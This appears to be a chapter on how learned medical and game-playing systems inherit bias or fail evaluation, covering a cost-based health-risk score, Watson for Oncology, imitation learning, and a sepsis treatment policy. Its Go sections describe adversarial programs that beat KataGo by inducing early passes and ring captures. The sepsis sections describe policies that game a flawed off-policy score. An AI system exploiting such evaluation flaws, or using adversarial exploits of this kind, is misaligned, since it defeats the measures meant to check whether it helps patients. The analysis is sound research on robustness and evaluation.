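Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap. If a White patient just above the threshold had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they gave the Black patient the place, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital probably couldn't reach that figure by changing the label, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, and a real model would have to predict them.

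The researchers also trained three models in the same way, each on a different label and without race as an input. The next table covers the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
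| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then used a new label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

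Human review had not corrected the problem. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Which test finds which bias

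Collier tested the St George's program by changing only the applicant's race and sex, which took a few minutes and didn't require him to read the program. The same test would not have revealed the health-risk score's racial bias, because race wasn't one of its inputs. Exposing that bias required comparing the scores with patients' actual health, and outside researchers rarely have the scores, the inputs and the medical records together.

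A comparison with outcomes would have been hard to use at St George's, because the school had no record of how rejected applicants would have done as students there.

| | St George's program | Health-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bias entered | Weights that Franglen set to match the panel's decisions | The choice of cost as the label |
| Did it use race? | Yes, inferred from name and birthplace | No |
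| What exposed it | Changing one applicant's race and sex | Comparing scores with patients' health, by race |
| Repair | The school revised its admissions procedures | The manufacturer tested a new label, with the same inputs |
| What remained | Possible bias in the human panels | 16% of the measured excess |

Both audits needed information about race. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the groups because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. If the hospital had deleted that information to prevent discrimination, the score would have been just as biased and the bias much harder to find. Other companies can run the same comparison, and Milliman (2020) designed a similar test of its own risk score, MARA.

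Readable rules were not enough at St George's, where the program discriminated for years despite its explicit weights. Franglen and Evans knew about the penalties, but many other staff did not know what the program contained. Collier exposed the discrimination with a test that would have worked equally well on a neural network with the same inputs. Readability seems to have mattered more afterwards, when the explicit weights gave the commission concrete evidence. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was common at British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

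But the cause of the bias in the learned score was also easy to see. Someone had decided that the model should predict cost, and a reader can question that decision without knowing anything about machine learning. Predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used risk scores, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

Explicit weights make one kind of repair easier. Franglen could quickly have set the penalties for race and sex to zero. That might not have been enough, because he had tuned the program as a whole to match the panel, and other weights could have favoured the same applicants indirectly. It also would not have changed the panels. The Independent later reported two surveys of British medical schools, one of which found that white students were up to five times as likely to get a place as ethnic minority students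 with similar grades.

### Language models that give medical advice

Large language models learn from text and can answer medical questions in ordinary language. Auditors can test them as Collier tested the admissions program, but with thousands of cases. In a study described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

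*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, given the same medical facts, all nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for people with high incomes. Medical guidelines did not support these differences. Bias can therefore lead to more care as well as less, and an unnecessary invasive procedure can harm a patient.

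The direction of bias can also vary between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women.

*Same child, different risk* cites work by Omiye and colleagues, who found that four major commercial language models also repeated debunked medical claims about race. RULE280 may have contained a false belief too, but a critic could find the rule, read its justification and delete it, whereas a language model has no separate rule to delete.

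Changing a patient's details is a fair test only if those details shouldn't affect the advice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how urgently five models would treat emergency patients, swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 cases and left out 22 in which the illness was linked to sex. It chose each new name from the same racial group so the swap wouldn't also change the patient's apparent race. The audit found gender bias in a consistent direction even though the models' ratings were calibrated against hospital admissions within each group, so an auditor who checked only calibration could have missed it. Hospital staff decide whom to admit, so admissions may contain the same kind of bias as the panel's decisions at St George's.

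An audit also has to distinguish errors that understate urgency from errors that overstate it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore counts changes that make a child's case seem less urgent separately from changes that make it seem more urgent. If a model understates the urgency of some children's cases and overstates that of others equally often, the average change can be zero even though the children whose urgency it understates wait longer.

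## Watson for Oncology: learning from experts' recommendations

Some learned systems take their labels from advice given by experts, or by a program that experts built. The admissions program at St George's similarly copied a panel, though a person set its weights. Learning from advice is attractive because specialists supply the judgement and nobody has to write rules. The best-known attempt in medicine is Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment.

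### Training on invented patients

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer centre in New York, to train Watson for Oncology. Hospital staff enter a patient's details, and the program marks possible treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended, with links to published evidence. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of training cases that serves as the system's "ground truth", the answers it treats as correct. The breast cancer module has 270 attributes, such as tumour characteristics and earlier treatment, and experts had checked that each was relevant.

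At first the developers used records of real MSK patients. IBM then switched to "synthetic" cases, which MSK doctors and IBM engineers made up to represent groups of the hospital's patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) revealed that by July 2017 IBM had used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, the largest and smallest totals among eight cancers. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer.

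MSK gave two reasons for the switch. Cancer treatment changes quickly, so old records contain outdated choices. Also, a record shows only the treatment that one patient received, whereas an invented case can come with several good options. The first reason is strong, because a system trained on old records would have faced a distribution shift from its first day. But doctors can invent only the patients they think of, which is also why MYCIN had coverage gaps, and a few hundred cases can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of so many attributes. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, told STAT that he would want some evidence that the invented patients resembled real ones.

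### The internal documents

STAT had seen parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. The slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

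Norden largely blamed the training. Nobody had consulted a statistician about the number of cases, MSK's preferences sometimes differed from national guidelines, and the system was slow to reflect new research.

STAT found no mention of harm to patients. MSK replied that it believed the bevacizumab advice came from a system test, and that the treating doctor must always make the decision. IBM said it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, with national guidelines for several cancers. Healthcare Dive reported that IBM also said the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals.

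Neither reply disputes that one or two doctors for each type of cancer had trained the system on invented patients, but IBM's executives had given customers a different impression. Two months before STAT's report, senior vice-president John Kelly said at a company event that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". A hospital that believed him would have expected advice based on thousands of real patients.

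An outsider can't tell whether the program learned the bevacizumab error from a specialist. A specialist may have recommended the drug for a similar invented patient and overlooked the bleeding. Alternatively, the specialists may have labelled every case correctly but had no bleeding patients among them, which would have left the program without an example of when to withhold the drug. Correcting the label would address the first fault, but the second would require new cases.

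Norden suggested either adding more cases or starting from standard guidelines and marking where MSK's approach differed. STAT could not establish whether IBM did either. In January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Agreement in several countries

IBM promoted the product with studies of *concordance*, the share of cases in which Watson and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. The Indian and Thai rates in the next table come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Shanghai rate from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

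| Place | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | 638 breast cancers | 93% |
| Thailand | 590 cases of nine cancers | 81% for past cases, 80% for new ones |
| Shanghai | 250 colorectal cancers | 91% overall, 72% for stage II rectal cancer |
| Copenhagen | 31 virtual patients | About a third matched, a third were similar and a third were completely different |

The Danish doctors thought that Watson gave too much weight to American studies. In a Chinese study, the main reason for disagreement was cost.

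The rates also depend on what counts as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea. In the seven studies that gave full details, covering 1,738 patients, the doctors' choice was one of Watson's recommended treatments for 55% of patients. If treatments marked "for consideration" also count, agreement rises to 84%. For 10% of patients, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and for 6% their choice was not among Watson's options.

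Norden had been open about the limits of such studies. According to *Study*, a Fierce Biotech news article on an early version of the Indian results, he said that the researchers had not set out to show whether Watson or the doctors were right. In his 2017 slides, he wrote more bluntly that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better design, similar to that of the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. MYCIN's creator, Edward Shortliffe, co-wrote the paper, and IBM paid for the study. Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment in 166 of 313 comparisons. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment was Watson's.

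| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

A plain concordance study would have counted all 147 disagreements against Watson, but the panel found its treatment acceptable in 72 of them. The panel rejected Watson's treatment 75 times and the doctors' 47 times. It did not review the 166 identical choices, so these figures leave out any mistakes that Watson and the doctors shared. The panel also defined "acceptable" as following the hospital's own practice, which favours the hospital's doctors. Practice had changed by the time the panel met in 2019, which may explain some of the 28 cases where it rejected both treatments.

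### What agreement says about error

Suppose a teacher is wrong in 10% of cases and a learner disagrees with the teacher in 5%. In the other 95%, they give the same answer, so both are right or both are wrong.

Out of 100 cases, the learner does best if all five disagreements fall among the teacher's ten mistakes and the learner is right each time. It then makes five mistakes. It does worst if all five fall among the 90 cases the teacher got right, because it then makes those five mistakes as well as the teacher's ten. In general, if the teacher's error rate is $e_T$, the learner's is $e_L$ and they disagree at rate $d$, then

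$$e_T - d \le e_L \le e_T + d$$

The learner's error rate is therefore between 5% and 15%, and the agreement rate alone can't show where in that range it falls. To find out, someone has to judge the disagreements by another standard, as the Bangkok panel did. A learner that always agreed with the teacher would be wrong in exactly 10% of cases, because it would repeat all the teacher's mistakes.

The bound holds only for cases like those used to measure the 5%. If the learner disagrees with the teacher in 30% of cases at a foreign hospital, and the teacher would still be wrong in 10% there, the learner could be wrong in as many as 40%. If each case has only one right answer, the learner must be wrong in at least 20%, because it can be right in a disagreement only when the teacher is wrong, which happens in 10% of cases. The teacher's error rate may also change, since an MSK specialist's usual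 choice could be wrong for a patient whose hospital can't supply the drug.

A system can also agree closely with experts because it was trained on their decisions. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a study in which Lin and colleagues trained models on a cancer team's decisions about drug treatment for breast cancer. In one version of the chemotherapy comparison, the best model recommended chemotherapy for 93% of the patients the team wanted to treat with it, and recommended against it for 89% of the rest. American guidelines matched the team for 97% of the first group but only 12% of the second. The team's decisions were used both to train the model and to test it, so these results don't show that the model gave better advice than the guidelines.

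### What the examples leave out

A label usually leaves out the expert's reasons. Watson displayed articles, but an article can support a treatment without being the reason an MSK specialist preferred it.

A model trained on an adviser's recommendations can also fail to learn which cases the adviser doesn't cover. MYCIN displayed a notice that it covered only three kinds of infection. A model trained on MYCIN's drug recommendations would not reproduce that notice unless the developers put it in the labels, and could recommend drugs for pneumonia without any warning. It would also copy the advice MYCIN gave when a rule was missing, such as the supportive treatment for the woman with *Cryptococcus*.

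In the invented example of two hospitals, the expert rule was right for 68 patients in 100, wrong for 12 and gave no answer for 20. Suppose developers train a model on the 80 answers and it reproduces all of them, so its agreement with the rule is 100%. The model also answers for the other 20 patients. If it is right for 10 of them, it gets 78 patients right and 22 wrong. More patients get correct advice, but the number of silent failures rises from 12 to 22. To keep "no answer" as a label, the developers would have had to collect the cases that the expert declined, which a file of recommendations doesn't normally include.

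A newer design is meant to keep the reasons. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Color Health that checks which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. A language model translates a written guideline into logical rules, which experts then review. For each patient, a language model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the questions that the rules depend on, and cites sentences from the medical record. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the answers.

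A doctor can correct a wrong answer before it affects the advice, and when a guideline changes, experts edit only the affected rules. Al-Dajani and colleagues point out that with a model trained on examples, developers would first have to find and remove the outdated ones. They report accuracy above 95% for breast and colon cancer, but this is the developers' own figure, and finding missing tests is probably easier than choosing a treatment.

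### Advice over many steps

Cancer treatment is a series of decisions, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next. Suppose a program trained on specialists' examples recommends too high a dose in the second round of chemotherapy, and the drug damages the patient's kidneys. The specialists would not have given that dose, so none of their examples shows how to treat a patient in this state in the third round, and the program is more likely to make another mistake.

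Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert and $\hat\pi$ a learner that departs from the expert's choice at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The next table gives the expected number of wrong steps for a learner with an error rate of 1%.

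| Steps | It recovers after each mistake | It never recovers | Bound ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

If the learner never recovers from a mistake, five times as many steps lead to about 20 times as many wrong steps. At 100 steps the bound is not useful, since no learner can get more than 100 steps wrong.

The Bangkok study could not have detected this problem. Doctors had treated all the patients without seeing Watson's advice, so that advice had no effect on the cases Watson was tested on.

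One remedy is to train the learner on situations it reaches itself. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, record the situations it reaches, and have the expert label each with the right action. They add these labels to the earlier examples, retrain the learner and repeat. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the growth is close to linear in $T$.

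Ross and colleagues tested the method on video games, where a crash does no harm. Using it in a hospital would mean carrying out bad advice to learn how to recover from it, so developers would need simulated patients. Even an expert can't repair the damage from some mistakes, and then $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the error bound again grows with the square of $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, consulting the expert during training gives no advantage over learning from recorded examples.

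### When a learner beats its teachers

The agreement bound allows a learner to make fewer mistakes than its teacher, and this does happen. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when each played 300 games against a chess engine. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did no better than the best of those players.

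The improvement came from how the networks chose moves. A trained network gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it makes the players' mistakes about as often as they did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a learner that chooses this way can't beat the best expert. If the network nearly always picks the most probable move, it is in effect taking a majority vote among the players.

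Suppose three specialists are each wrong in 10% of cases, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two treatments to choose from. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three learned the same mistaken habit at the same hospital, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks needed varied training data to outperform the players, and they link the third network's failure to a lack of variety. Watson had only one or two doctors for each cancer, so there was almost no majority to draw on. Training can average out one doctor's random slips, but it reproduces a consistent preference, such as MSK's departures from national guidelines.

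*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging of errors *skill denoising* and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can surpass its teachers, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. The study used simulated experts, so whether medical models improve on their teachers in these ways remains an open question.

Chess also has a result that doesn't depend on the teachers' opinion, which the concordance studies lacked. The networks won games against an engine. If the researchers had scored the networks by agreement with the players, every improvement on a player's move would have counted as an error.

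## Systems that learn from reward: Go programs and a treatment policy

The chess networks learned to predict human moves, and the researchers used wins only to test them. A program can also learn from wins directly. It then doesn't depend on teachers who make mistakes, but its builders have to define a good result exactly, and the program has to try a huge number of choices. The board game Go suits this method because its rules determine the winner and a lost game harms nobody.

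### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it.

DeepMind (2017), which built the AlphaGo programs, says the early versions first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while a second learned to predict the winner. In March 2016, one of these versions, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

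*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It had the rules and a single network that started with random parameters. For any position, the network returns a probability $p$ for each possible move and a prediction $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

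Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there. The more simulations pass through a move, the more likely the program is to play it. The search turns the network's first guesses $p$ into better probabilities, $\pi$.

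The program plays both sides until the game ends. It stores each position with the search's probabilities $\pi$ and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small if the network predicted the result well, and the second shrinks as $p$ gets closer to $\pi$. The third penalizes large parameters. Suppose the network gave $v = 0.6$ for a player who won, and rated two moves at 0.5 each, while the search gave them 0.8 and 0.2. The first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.69. If training changes the network's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the second term falls to 0.50, its minimum for these search probabilities. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces better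 moves to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Training without human games explains only part of this win, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. A later version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same basic algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-made inputs, so this match is a better test of what the human data contributed.

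Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It matched them more often than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. Ranking the two programs by agreement with experts would therefore have favoured the weaker player.

AlphaGo Zero learned some basic skills surprisingly late. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

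### A weak player that beats a very strong program

KataGo is a free Go program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, but with a few hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones a ladder could capture. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they couldn't see its parameters.

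An adversary program trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

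The researchers attacked the repaired program and found another weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo and 95.7% against the repaired one. In these games KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

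The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that lead.

KataGo also gave no useful warning that it was losing, even though it reports its own confidence. For most of a game it went on to lose, it typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

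Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. If one opponent in 1,000 had known how to exploit it, KataGo could have lost every game against those opponents and still have won 99.9% of its games overall.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary could hardly win, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the new KataGo, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

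Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. They built a Go program with a different kind of network as the third defence. The next table shows how often a newly trained adversary won, and includes the earlier results.

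| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

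The rows are only roughly comparable, since the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences made attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version used 512 search steps, but only about 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo could learn to beat any one fixed attack with little computing power. But a new attack usually needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program.

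Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but of a different size or with different stones inside. Human players hardly notice these differences, and novices can learn the defence from a short explanation. Another adversary, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps.

### Self-play or the network?

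Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Even these low win rates are evidence of the weakness, because a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. Human players have since used the same trick against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai.

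This transfer doesn't identify the cause, because the programs probably all shared both a training method and a type of network. They used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks explain the fault by building a program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games, so it couldn't have copied the fault from KataGo. It lost to ring attacks too, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the new program.

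Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. If neither copy of a program can attack a ring, misjudging one doesn't lose games, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

But self-play doesn't explain why the networks still failed on small variations after training on so many ring positions. It seems more likely that self-play created the weakness and that the way these networks generalise made it hard to fix. A stronger test would be to train an equally good program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it.

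### A treatment policy learned from hospital records

The AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London, learned from treatment that doctors had already given, because a hospital can't let a program treat millions of patients at random to find out who survives. It recommends doses for intensive care patients who already have sepsis, whereas the sepsis score warns staff. The AI Clinician covers intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, explains that doctors traditionally give fluids until these stop helping and then start vasopressors, but still disagree about the right balance.

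*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, describes a system built from 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour periods. A patient's *state* in each period is one of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An *action* combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 choices. The *reward* comes only at the end, and is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

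The researchers used 80% of the stays to count how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. Suppose that after one dose, 70% of patients moved to a state worth 60 points and 30% to a state worth 10. Ignoring a small discount for delay, that dose is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 points. The program calculates these values for every action in every state, picks the best action in each state, recalculates, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The result is a *policy*, a recommended action for every state.

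There are 18,750 combinations of state and action, and the training records contained roughly 200,000 four-hour periods, so each combination had about ten examples on average. Many must have had far fewer. The researchers therefore restricted the policy to actions that doctors had taken fairly often in each state.

The researchers built 500 policies, selected one using the remaining Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. A gain that large would be remarkable, because by the researchers' account 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed.

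### Scoring a policy that nobody has tried

The 84.5 is an estimate, because no patient had received treatment under the policy. The researchers used *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. A patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the chance that the new policy would choose the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the chance that a doctor would. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. If the policy allows only one action in each state, a single different dose makes the weight zero and removes the patient from the calculation.

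Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how few patients can remain. They trained similar policies on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for about four periods, compared with an average of 13. This is unsurprising because if doctors choose the recommended action half the time, they will match it 13 times in a row for about one patient in 8,000.

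The method can also make a terrible policy look good. In one of the group's comparisons, a policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors scored highest. The estimate used only patients from whom doctors had withheld both treatments, and those patients were not very ill.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis, receive neither treatment, and 5% of them die. The other 800 are seriously ill, all receive treatment, and 25% die. The doctors' policy is worth 58 points, because 79% of patients survive and 21% die. The estimate for never treating anyone is 90 points, because it counts only the 200 mild cases. The records don't show how many of the other 800 would have died without treatment.

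Komorowski and colleagues also supported their policy by showing that patients who received doses close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate, and that the rate rose as doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The sickest patients get the largest doses and die most often, so the curve can appear whatever the policy recommends.

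Gottesman and colleagues published their analysis before the AI Clinician paper appeared, so they were criticising evaluation methods, not that system. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, co-wrote the analysis.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar oddity in the published results. In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They built their own version of the system and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while its policy advised no treatment. They argued that a policy could "game the system" by differing from the doctors in difficult cases, because those patients' deaths would then not count against it.

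They also objected to the four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one period, the record may show a normal average and a dose of vasopressor. A program could learn from this that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter's group had not reproduced their system. Jeter's group had used one-hour periods, its own model, and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski's group argued that one patient's chart from a different model could not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They also pointed out that their policy gave more vasopressor than doctors did, so it had clearly not learned to withhold treatment. They accepted that their four-hour periods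 were coarse.

The reply is convincing about the chart and vasopressors but weaker on the score. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug policy did well because the estimate kept only the healthiest patients. But the same method discards patients when it scores the AI Clinician, and those who remain may be unusual in some less obvious way. They concede that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, which is where the advice would change a patient's treatment.

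The researchers' simulated patients also died at almost the same rate as the real ones, 22.47% compared with 22.5%. But the simulation followed the doctors' decisions, so it doesn't test what would happen under different ones. Scoring the policy at the 128 other hospitals is a better safeguard, because a policy that scored well in Boston by luck would probably have scored worse there. It can't correct a bias in the scoring method, though, since the researchers used the same method there as in Boston.

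The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The original paper had called for clinical trials, so the two disagreed less about readiness than the tone suggests.

### Raising the score without helping the patient

The policy of never treating anyone scored high without achieving the survival that the score was supposed to measure. Survival was a sensible goal, but the researchers' method of estimating it was flawed. A program that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find such flaws, because a policy looks better when its value is overestimated.

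Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy they had trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of minimal treatment for these patients, the program gave it a better score. Severe illness had made treatment look harmful, whereas in the pneumonia records intensive treatment had made asthma look protective.

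The reward itself can also be wrong. A patient who survives with permanently damaged kidneys earns the AI Clinician the same +100 as one who recovers completely. Jeter and colleagues wanted to add a reward for keeping blood pressure normal. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving such measurements can worsen long-term survival, and that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". A program with that reward might keep raising the dose as long as the reading improved. Blood pressure would then be a proxy for recovery, as cost was for illness in the health-risk score.

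Limiting the treatments a policy can choose from can also distort it. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that decided only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had apparently learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

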